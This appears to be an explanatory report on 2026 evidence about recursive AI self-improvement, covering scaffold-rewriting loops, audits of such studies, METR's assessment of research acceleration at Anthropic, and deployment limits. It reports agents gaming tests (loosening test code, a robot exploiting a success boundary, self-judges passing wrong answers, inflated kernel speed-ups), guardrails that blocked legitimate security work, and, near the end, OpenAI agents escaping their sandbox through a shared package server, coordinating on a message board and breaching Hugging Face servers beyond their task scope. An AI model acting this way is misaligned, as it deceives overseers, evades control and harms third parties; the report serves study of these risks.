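*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer experiment at the company Weco AI. Their system, AIDE², rewrites an agent that does AI research tasks, such as training a model to reach a target score or improving another agent's prompts. Each round has four steps.

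1. A rewriting agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, reads the earlier versions and their grades and proposes a change to the best one.
2. The changed agent, running on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash, works through the research tasks with a fixed dollar budget for each. It can see a public score as it works.
3. The system grades the agent's chosen solutions on private data and averages the results.
4. If the average beats the current best, the changed agent becomes the starting point for the next rewrite.

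The fixed budget stops an agent from scoring better by using more resources. The private data guard against solutions that fit only the public score. This mattered because about a quarter of the rejected rewrites had beaten the current best on the public score.

The system tried 99 rewrites in eight days and accepted seven, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own production agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749.

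Seven acceptances sound like steady progress, but luck alone would produce several. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, work out what happens if no proposal is any better than the original and the scores differ only by independent random noise. The $i$-th score is then the highest so far with probability $1/i$, so a loop with 99 proposals should accept

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\dots+\frac{1}{100}\approx 4.2$$

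of them on average. The standard deviation is about 1.9, which puts seven acceptances only 1.5 standard deviations above the average. Two repeats of the AIDE² run accepted two and four. Real noise isn't fully independent, so this is a rough comparison, but it means that the number of acceptances is weak evidence of improvement.

The better evidence comes from four benchmarks that had no influence on the search. The table gives the scores of the starting agent, the best agents after rounds 47 and 85, and Weco's human-engineered agent.

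| Benchmark | Start | Round 47 | Round 85 | Human-engineered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1536 | 1713 | 1790 | 1511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions, percentile) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (research code, mean improvement) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (gain in forecast skill) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The gains are real and carry over to new tasks, including weather forecasting, which was unlike anything in the search. They also came early, since between rounds 47 and 85 the contest score clearly rose but the other three scores barely moved.

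The gains also carried over to stronger models, though unevenly. With $20 per run on ALE-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 in the rewritten scaffold, while Anthropic's much more expensive Claude Fable 5 scored 1796 in the original one. On that test, switching to the better scaffold therefore raised the score more than switching to the better model. Part of the difference may come from a defect in the original scaffold, whose prompts kept growing until 48 of its runs at this budget hit the model's length limit and stopped early. On MLE-Bench, the new scaffold did not measurably improve Fable 5's performance.

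Most of the accepted changes were routine improvements to how the agent worked. The original agent always built on its highest-scoring solution and put its entire history into every prompt. The final one divides its effort among five styles of solution, tries a different style on its best result every five steps, and keeps only a short summary of past work. By the end of a run, its prompts were typically about 50 times smaller than the original's on two of the benchmarks, which left more of the budget for further attempts. One added rule, meant to avoid lucky scores, never changed which solution the agent picked in the runs that Srikanth and colleagues replayed.

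Each rewrite built on the last, but Weco's human-engineered agent wrote all of them. Srikanth and colleagues separately tested an improved agent in that role, in what they call an ignition test. The round-47 agent and the human-engineered agent each ran the loop three times from the same starting point, for 50 rounds each time. The average final grades were 0.780 for the round-47 agent and 0.782 for the human-engineered one. The round-47 agent seemed to get near its final grade in about half as many rounds, but the three runs varied too much to establish this, and Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive. More runs would have been too expensive.

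An outside company ran this experiment on models whose weights it could not change, so the experiment is direct evidence of what a customer can do by changing the scaffold. It shows a useful gain over about a week, but no sign yet that the gain is self-reinforcing.

### Whether the improver improves

Studies of self-improving systems rarely test, under equal conditions, whether a later version is better at making improvements than an earlier one. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 114 studies, including 90 that describe their own system as recursively self-improving. Of those 90, 60% tested the final system on tasks that had not been used to select it, and 22% repeated the whole loop at least once and checked the outcomes on separate tests. Twenty-six studies claimed that the improvement procedure itself had got better. Nearly all of these offered some comparison, but only four ran an earlier and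 a later improver from identical starting points with the same budget.

Improvers should be compared from identical starting points because a loop changes the agent and its improver together. Suppose that any improver can add 0.1 to the score of agent A and 0.8 to the score of agent B. If the old improver worked on A and the new one on B, the new one would look eight times as good even though they are equally able. Gains can also understate an improver's progress, since they tend to shrink near the top of a scale even if the improver is getting better. Running the same loop for longer doesn't separate the improver's ability from the agent's room for improvement, so experimenters have to swap the improvers between agents.

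Four studies compared an original improver with a later version. The Self-Taught Optimizer found mixed results, as its rewritten improver helped when GPT-4 did the work but not with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. The other three comparisons favoured the later improver. In one of them, on a system called MetaRSI, the original improver added 4.9 points to a copy of the system and the updated improver added 7.2 to an identical copy. This is a real gain in the ability to improve, but a single swap cannot show whether the next step would be as large, which is information that growth models require.

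Chen, Zhu and Zheng also collected cases in which gains faded. ECG-RSI, which retrains a model on data it selects, gained 13.07 points on outside benchmarks in its first round, 3.01 in its second and 0.38 in its third. DataFoundry did best after two rounds, and a third cut its finance score from 66.1 to 58.3. The Mendel Gödel Machine, a relative of the Darwin version, rose from 50.8% to 93.2% on the 60 problems it evolved on, but gained only 10 to 13 points on two other coding benchmarks. These cases don't show how common fading is, because most of the studies didn't report the paired scores needed to detect it.

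The audit also has weaknesses. An AI assistant did the first round of classification, and its answers matched the final ones only 81% of the time in a random sample of 30 studies that people rechecked. Most of the remaining classifications had no individual human check. But the evidence looked worse in the rechecked sample, where only 45% of the self-described recursive studies tested on tasks not used for selection, compared with 60% overall. The counts also reflect what researchers published, so a missing comparison doesn't mean that the improver failed to improve. A loop with a fixed improver can still produce a much better agent, as AIDE² did, and that matters for safety whether or not the loop is called recursive.

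### Agents that game their tests

An agent may raise its score without getting better at the task. During SIFT's Polyglot runs, the model that proposed patches sometimes suggested loosening the test, for example by allowing more time or retries. Fu and colleagues blocked this by restricting which files the model could change and rejecting any patch that touched the test code. In a robotics study that Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe, the loop kept accepting changes that passed every check, while the robot failed at the target task throughout 123 rounds. The robot had learned to stop exactly on the boundary that the checking program counted as a success.

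A related problem is that a model grading itself can pass more of its answers without getting more of them right. In one self-play study, the share of answers that the model's own judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same errors, so a second AI judge may not provide an independent check.

AIDE² is a partial exception. Srikanth and colleagues had its agents speed up kernels, then checked whether the kernels were still faster inside real training code. They counted a result as gaming if less than half of the speed-up remained or if the kernel crashed. The gaming rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 32% for the final one, compared with 39% for the human-engineered agent. Nobody had selected directly for less gaming. The private grading probably helped, since it gave no reward for solutions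 that did well only on the public score, but the experiment could not show which rewrites caused the change.

A self-improvement loop that raises only the agent's score doesn't make the agent more capable, so gaming the score slows takeoff. It also makes takeoff harder to track, because the agent has learned to inflate the scores people would watch for signs of acceleration.

### Agents that train models

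Several researchers in 2026 tried the retraining route instead, and gave agents both weights to change and computers to change them on.

In *Recursive Self-Improvement Through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) used one model for every job in the loop: Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model small enough for a research group to train. The model plans how to divide a research task among several copies of itself, tries the plan, compares the result with its previous best, and revises the plan. Once it has good plans for eight tasks, it runs each plan several times and picks its best attempts. The researchers then fine-tune the model on those attempts, and the updated model starts the cycle again.

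Over two cycles, the model's win rate against the original on three held-out tasks rose from 53.9% to 69.9%. On four public research benchmarks, it scored 1.2 to 1.6 times as much per token of output. It also became better at judging and planning. This is one of the four studies that passed the audit's test for a better improver. But Chen, Zhu and Zheng have doubts about the grading. One of the two outside judges was the model that had written the synthetic tasks, and scores hardly changed on two benchmarks where running code decides the result. The model may therefore have improved partly at producing what AI judges like.

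In a test closer to what a developer does, *RSI Arena* (2026) gave ten agents, each running on a different recent model, up to 1,000 hours of GPU time to train a language model themselves. The agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, closing a median of 76% of the gap to the reference, an instruction-following model from NVIDIA, across 12 benchmarks. The next two closed 57% and 52%.

This goes well beyond the weak model that Conitzer obtained with far less computing power. But within the experiment, agents that used more computing power did not do much better. The agent on Gemini 3.8 Flash used only 19 GPU-hours, and people preferred its model to two others whose agents had used about 1,000 each. Across the ten agents, the correlation between GPU-hours and benchmark progress was −0.01. The sample is small and the agents also differ in ability, so this doesn't show that computing power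 is unimportant, but it does suggest that knowing what to run mattered more at this scale. The measure also counts catching up with a model that people had already built as progress, whereas a takeoff would require agents to go beyond the best existing models.

### Speeding up code that experts have already optimised

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, comes closer to that requirement. Volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight GPUs. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. Some of the methods are useful outside the contest, such as Muon, an optimiser invented for the speedrun and now widely used.

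AI systems have set records there. *Aster* (2026) describes an automated research system that cut the record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds in eight attempts, a gain of 1.6%. Two earlier AI systems, Locus and Hiverge, had gained 0.9% and 1.3%. By April 2026, METR (2026) had counted four recent contributions credited to AI agents. But people mostly publish the attempts that worked, so we can't tell from a list of records how much an agent achieves for a given amount of money.

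METR (2026) set out to measure that in a second study, published in July. It defines an agent's *expenditure horizon* as the budget at which the agent and a human expert would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value only below that budget. Interviews with two leading contributors suggested that a person needs about 16 hours to achieve a 1% speed-up, with much of that time spent on ideas that fail. METR prices this work at roughly $2,500 and calls the estimate highly uncertain.

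METR then did six long agent runs, starting from a March 2026 record of about 86 seconds. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that each run could spend up to $10,000 on computing and operating costs, and gives the results by model. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR retested the code. GPT-5.5 achieved a real improvement of about 1%, and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. At METR's estimated price, a human expert with $10,000 would have achieved about 4%. The best expenditure horizon was about $3,300, compared with an estimated $250,000 of human effort on the whole contest.

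Even if an agent beats a human on the first $1,000, running it ten times doesn't give ten times the gain. METR's explanation is that agents can find only certain types of improvement. The first run finds most of these and later runs find little, whereas a human with the same budget can find improvements the agents can't. If so, running more copies of the same model would not remove the limit. The contest's maintainer gave a similar impression. He judged about 70% of the best models' changes fit to include and admired one low-level optimisation by GPT-5.5, but thought most of the others were adjustments to settings. Some runs also produced false gains, such as a fast time from switching off parts of the training just before the finish.

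These results are probably already out of date as a measure of the best agents, because the tested models predate Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. METR's set-up was also wasteful, with experiments making up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR expects a leaner set-up to reach the same gains for less money but not to go much further. *TasteVal* (2026) compared newer models with human experts on experimental research tasks. The human results varied widely, and there was no clear evidence that a larger GPU budget would have put the expert baseline ahead of the models. If that holds for harder problems, the crossing point that defines an expenditure horizon will disappear, and agents will be the better choice at any budget. If this were true across all frontier AI research, METR would regard it as automated AI research by many definitions.

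The trend looks far steeper on a training-code task at Anthropic. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, reports that Claude models sped up the code by a factor of about 3 in May 2025 and about 52 in April 2026. Models clearly improved a lot at this work within a year, but the 52-fold speedup is weaker evidence about frontier research. Code that an agent can make 52 times faster was at least 52 times slower than it needed to be, whereas volunteers had already removed most of the easy inefficiencies from the speedrun code before METR's agents began. A developer's main training code is presumably more like the speedrun code.

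### Research without a score

The experiments so far all gave the agent a score to improve, but much of AI research has no such score, and someone must first decide which question is worth asking.

*rTaste* (2026) tested part of this by having agents propose small experiments, which other agents then carried out. The second group delivered 397 of 415 experiments on the first attempt, in a median of 12 minutes. A single agent's five proposals cost about $15 to produce and run, so $100 bought about 33 experiments, of which 13 were sound, valuable and new. That is cheap compared with human research, though somebody still has to identify those 13. Auditors judged 18% of the experiments that Claude Opus 5.5 implemented to be unsound, compared with 3% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

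Agents have done worse on whole research projects. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) reports two case studies in which agents worked on research questions from papers that were not yet public. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a general rate of failure, but they fit the pattern in the speedrun, where agents could write and test code quickly but seldom had an original idea.

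How far the successes carry over to AI development therefore depends on how much of that work resembles a contest with a score, and METR thinks some of it does. Developers can often check cheaply whether a change has improved fine-tuning or made a finished model faster to run, and a loop like AIDE² could work on those problems for weeks. Methods for the main stage of training are harder to test, because one that looks good in a small test may fail at full size. Finding out can take millions of dollars' worth of computing, so an agent working on these methods would get far fewer than 99 attempts.

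## Evidence from inside the AI companies

An AI developer can use its best model for its own research months before any customer sees it, without the public product's limits and with far more computing power. In a comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford guesses that the companies run their AIs with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as outside users do. If a self-improvement loop is forming anywhere, it should show up inside these companies first. Outsiders have had little evidence to judge by, though, because most of the published figures come from the companies themselves.

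### Code share and research led by Claude

By Anthropic's own count, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged (accepted into its shared codebase) in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

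Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated what the eightfold figure implies for research output. Kwa (2026) assumed that a line of code was still worth as much as before 2025 and applied several standard economic models of how coding combines with other work. Under every model, coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's total output. Others at METR disagree, and Kwa notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did. The assumption about lines of code seems the weakest part, because if AI-written code takes twice as many lines to do the same job, an eightfold rise in lines is only a fourfold rise in useful code.

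Anthropic also reported that Claude succeeded at 76% of the hardest and least specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Tom's Hardware pointed out that all these figures were self-reported and unaudited, and that they appeared days after Anthropic filed to go public.

In September 2026, Anthropic added an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads". The share was 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work counted as led by Claude, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. The index is more relevant to self-improvement than a count of lines of code, because it measures who leads the research rather than who writes the code. But Claude's share of the work could rise to a quarter without Anthropic moving any faster, if people would otherwise have skipped those projects or if they spent the time they saved checking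 the results.

### Why self-reported speed-ups mislead

People's estimates of how much AI speeds up their work can be badly wrong, as METR found in a randomised trial published in July 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers did 246 real tasks on projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

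The tools in that trial are long out of date, so the slowdown is of little use for judging 2026 models. The lasting finding is the gap of nearly 40 percentage points between developers' estimates of their speed-up and the measured result. METR has also had difficulty repeating the experiment. In its follow-up, 30% to 50% of developers held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI (METR, 2026). These are probably the tasks where AI helps most, so METR regards its newer estimate as likely a lower bound. The study probably also misses the heaviest users of AI, whose speed-ups are the most relevant to AI companies.

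Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, and cited a survey of employees who used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and thought the survey provided little evidence either way, because the sample was small and because of how coarse the questions were and how they were framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because other evidence had since appeared that the model could not do research and development in key fields. METR also objected that AI might speed up research a great deal well before automating all of it, and this objection later looked more important.

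The fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's engineers reported in the spring of 2026 has the same problem, and it is unclear what the number means. The claim concerned Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced that April. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a strict reading, in which a fourfold speed-up would leave Anthropic indifferent between keeping its AI and having every technical employee work four hours for each hour on the clock, with no burnout and no AI. The speed-up would have to cover meetings, thinking and writing as well as code. The post calls it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful, and says that believing it would radically shorten its author's timelines.

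By October, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, about double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The figures came largely from informal Slack polls. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated them as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. Even if the estimate were accurate, a twelvefold gain on just over half of the work would only double overall speed.

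### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence so far comes from the companies' models rather than their staff. If AI is speeding up a company's research, its models should be improving faster than before. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, METR tried to measure whether Anthropic's models were improving faster and how much of any speedup came from AI.

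METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of the data it could see, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, algorithmic efficiency over time, spending on AI agents, and internal documents on autonomous research by agents. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics.

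Access to unreleased models mattered for estimating Anthropic's pace of progress. Three of them, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October 2026. Someone who saw only the public releases could argue that Anthropic had made one big jump with Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace. In the system card for Haiku 5.5, Anthropic estimated that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.7. According to Infobae, METR got a higher figure because it included the newer models.

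METR compared how fast Anthropic's models improved before and after October 2025 on AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread in which a commenter redrew METR's chart, gives the later rate as about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15.

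METR based its overall judgment on more than the index. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, METR says Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Members of the team had some disagreement, but METR as a group settled on a doubling.

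A developer can also speed up progress by buying more computers, so METR first had to rule out training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It is confident that compute was not the cause. Compute was growing in both periods, and METR concluded that faster growth in compute could not explain the change. METR is much less certain about what did cause it. It guesses that AI accounts for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the faster trend began.

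Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them, and that its fully autonomous contributions are still secondary, although METR saw signs that these will soon matter more. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to his summary, reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. So people at Anthropic are using AI to build better AI, which is still some way from a system that generates, judges and applies its own changes.

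METR also looked for the kinds of bottlenecks that growth models predict. It saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments, or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. METR says it isn't confident in this assessment, which changed several times as it received more detailed information. The finding would be important if it held up, because a shortage of compute for experiments is one of the main reasons to expect the loop to stall.

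Even if the doubling were certain, it would not establish a self-sustaining loop. If AI help made research twice as fast and then stayed equally useful, the index would rise along a steeper straight line. In a self-sustaining loop, the line would keep getting steeper, and one year of noisy scores is not enough to tell the two apart.

### Other explanations for the doubling

All of this is hard to check, mainly because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, which left researchers on both sides uncertain. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check. He argues that publishing exactly what is driving the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, and that the information is commercially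 sensitive. This is a reasonable argument, but it means that outsiders can examine the benchmark trend for themselves while mostly having to trust METR's judgment about its cause.

The index behind this trend consists of tasks that a program or another model can grade, and progress on those may be faster than on messy work. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two possible explanations for that lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the mixed comparison presumably hides some of its real gain.

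The LessWrong commenter nostalgebraist has a more specific alternative. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, he recalls that the industry's best score on Epoch's index also began rising about twice as fast in 2024, around when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. These models learn to work through a problem before answering, using large-scale reinforcement learning (practice on problems with a reward for correct answers). Almost all of the change came from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's showed nothing similar until late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, by about the same factor. Nobody credited coding agents for OpenAI's speed-up, because agents in 2024 weren't good enough. He asks why Anthropic's speed-up shouldn't be the same event a year later.

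This fits METR's view that causes other than AI mattered a lot in late 2025. The disagreement is about what has kept the pace up since. In nostalgebraist's reading, Anthropic's trend has been roughly straight since the break. If AI's share of the acceleration has been growing, as METR believes, while the total stayed about the same, then the other causes must have faded about as fast as AI's contribution grew. That could well have happened, since a new training method tends to give its easiest gains first. But the simpler account doesn't require this coincidence, and the evidence that could settle the matter has probably been redacted.

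Mythos complicates the trend further. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converts Mythos Preview's gain in index score over Claude Opus 4.6 into METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. It estimates a rise from about 12 hours to 87 in two months. Mythos belongs to a family of larger models than Opus, so some of the jump may reflect size. dprkay found that one jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, fits METR's data quite well. He agrees that the data rule out a jump with no change of slope.

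| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Index trend, preferred analysis (Bot Mutiny) | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Index trend, range across analysis choices (Lorica) | 1.1–2.9 |
| Index trend with all developers' models (Lorica) | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's estimate for Haiku 5.5 (Infobae) | 1.7 |
| Slope after a separate jump at Mythos (dprkay) | 1.63 |
| METR's overall judgment (Mowshowitz) | about 2 (perhaps 1.3–3) |

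These estimates share most of their data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. But every central estimate is above 1, and only the most sceptical analysis finds almost no acceleration. The claim that Anthropic sped up is fairly well supported, but the view that AI caused most of it is a judgment by people who saw the evidence.

Ramez Naam draws nearly the opposite lesson from data on how other companies use AI internally. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he extends his comparison of OpenAI's records with METR's benchmark to October and adds figures from Google. He finds that AI at both companies does far shorter real tasks than benchmarks suggest, and he argues that the gap is widening. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not released anything as detailed. His evidence gives good reason to doubt that a rising index means equally fast progress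 on messy work. Like his earlier estimate, it is weaker evidence about how much AI speeds up the people it assists.

METR compared Anthropic's public August 2026 Risk Report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration. That fits badly with the suspicion some readers will have about the timing, since Anthropic planned to go public later in November and investors might like to hear that its models are improving twice as fast. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* describes the offering as possibly the biggest ever. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although Anthropic supplied free tokens (use of its models), which METR used mostly for data analysis.

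### Anthropic's own threshold

The public version of the August report said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, but had not yet doubled its speed. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had lowered its confidence in this because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate and no longer detected improvements. The private version was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it gave a central estimate just under two, which the company thought more likely too high than too low, but acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 still said only that the speed-up was at least 1.5.

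The factor of two matters because Anthropic uses it in a formal threshold. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets safety commitments for stronger models, defines "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The version that took effect in July has two conditions, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall capability to advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the speedup must plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted text, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in the prospectus for its stock offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

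Part of this disagreement is about what the doubling compares. In August, Anthropic was comparing its pace with what its pace would have been at the same moment without AI, whereas METR's main figure compares the present with the past. If the pace has gone from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would now be 1.2, so AI makes research $2/1.2 \approx 1.7$ times as fast. On METR's central figures, Anthropic could therefore truthfully have said in October that AI had not doubled the speed of its research. But the threshold in the policy uses the comparison with the past and requires only that AI be a plausible cause, so someone can accept the August statement and still think, with Cotra, that Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

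METR takes a position between the two in its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agrees with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stands relative to the policy. That analysis will be worth comparing with METR's account, particularly on whether the pace has kept rising.

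### A public model rated High for self-improvement

On 17 November 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for self-improvement, the first model it had released externally at that level. OpenAI's rules for dangerous abilities, its Preparedness Framework, also include a more serious level called Critical. The April 2025 version defines both levels, though the wording behind the 2026 rating may differ. A model is High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. Critical means fully automated AI research. A model reaches it either by being a superhuman research scientist or by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeping this up for several months.

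By these definitions, High describes a loop that still includes people, much like the one METR found at Anthropic. Critical is much further off, because it requires a fivefold pace sustained for months, well beyond the doubling that METR estimates. This comparison is rough, since it sets one company's index trend against another's generations of models. But a High rating does rule out the assumption that companies keep models this useful for AI research to themselves.

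The release has little effect on how much an ordinary customer's agent can modify itself. "High" refers to the model's value to OpenAI's own researchers, and customers can use the model but don't have access to OpenAI's laboratory.

A rival AI company already has a laboratory, so it can use the public model to improve its own training code and experiments. The resulting improvements go into models that OpenAI doesn't control. Burtsev's model includes this kind of transfer between companies. OpenAI can limit or withdraw a rival's access, but it would first have to recognise what the rival was doing, and optimising a training program looks much like any other programming job.

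A public rating of a model also lags behind the self-improvement loop inside the company. A developer can use a model internally as soon as it finishes training, and its staff may already be working with the next one by the time customers get access.

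## What limits on a deployment prevent, and the cases in which they failed

When limits on customers hold, they determine which routes to takeoff are available to a customer's agent, but they don't slow research inside the company that sets them. Several of these limits failed in 2026.

A developer can keep the weights fixed during use, run the agent's code on an isolated machine, and cut or filter that machine's internet connection. It can give the agent credentials that open only what the task needs, cap how long the agent runs and how much it spends, and require a person to approve risky actions. It can release a model in stages, to a few trusted users first, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. It can also protect the weights from theft, including theft by its own agents. ChatGPT's code interpreter combined several of these limits in 2023.

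The table takes each limit on its own and assumes that it works.

| Limit | Scaffold change | Retraining | Successor development | Independent replication | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | Leaves open | Closes | Leaves open | Leaves open | The model learns nothing lasting from use, except through saved notes |
| Isolated execution | Narrows | Narrows | Leaves open | Narrows | No direct access to the user's own files and programs |
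| Restricted or no internet | Leaves open | Narrows | Leaves open | Narrows | No current information, downloads or purchases |
| Narrow credentials | Closes, if they exclude the agent's own code | Narrows | Leaves open | Narrows | More setting up, and tasks that stall for lack of permission |
| Caps on time and spending | Narrows | Narrows | Leaves open | Narrows | Long tasks stay unfinished |
| Human approval of actions | Narrows | Narrows | Leaves open | Narrows | Slow, and people get used to clicking yes |
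| Staged access | Narrows | Narrows | Narrows for rivals only | Narrows | Most users wait, including those who defend networks |
| Protection of the weights | Leaves open | Closes for outsiders | Leaves open | Narrows, since a substitute model might do | Little for customers, some friction for the developer's researchers |

Most entries are marked "narrows" because a limit usually removes one thing the agent needs or makes it harder to get. For example, a one-day cap on each run would have interrupted the eight-day AIDE² experiment, but a customer could save the best version and restart from it the next morning.

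Developers also run classifiers, programs that block dangerous requests and answers. These can also hinder legitimate work. When Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, investigated an attack on its systems in July 2026, guardrails on American frontier models interfered, and its staff turned to a Chinese open-weight model, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

Limits protect best when they fail independently. If two limits each fail in one run out of 100, and the failures are unrelated, both fail in one run out of 10,000. But if both depend on the same software, one flaw can defeat both, and the chance that both fail stays near one in 100. The attack on Hugging Face happened in roughly this way.

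### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The attackers were OpenAI's own agents. OpenAI was testing an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must write a working attack on a program with a known flaw. OpenAI had switched off its classifiers to measure what the models could do. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could download software packages from a server they all shared.

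The package server was part of the limits meant to isolate agents from each other and from the internet. Both limits failed when agents left messages for each other on the server and exploited a previously unknown flaw in it to reach the internet. OpenAI's technical report describes an agent that had already taken control of the virtual machine around its sandbox on 9 July. OpenAI's network controls still blocked its connection, so it reached the internet through the package server.

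Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines, and copied credentials and four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI did not discover its connection to the attack until 20 July, a day after an alert about separate agent activity on its own systems. It announced the connection on 21 July.

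Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs. Agents in training had reached the internet through the package server by 26 May, and around that time an internal team saw some of the disallowed access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. In early July agent traffic crashed the server, and staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server, removed the shared login and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day, agents had reached the internet again through a different flaw.

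METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the best account of what the agents were doing. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and that about 700 of those agents took part in the attack. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched did not take part. But of 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, over 90% joined it, even though agents recognised in their reasoning that it was out of scope.

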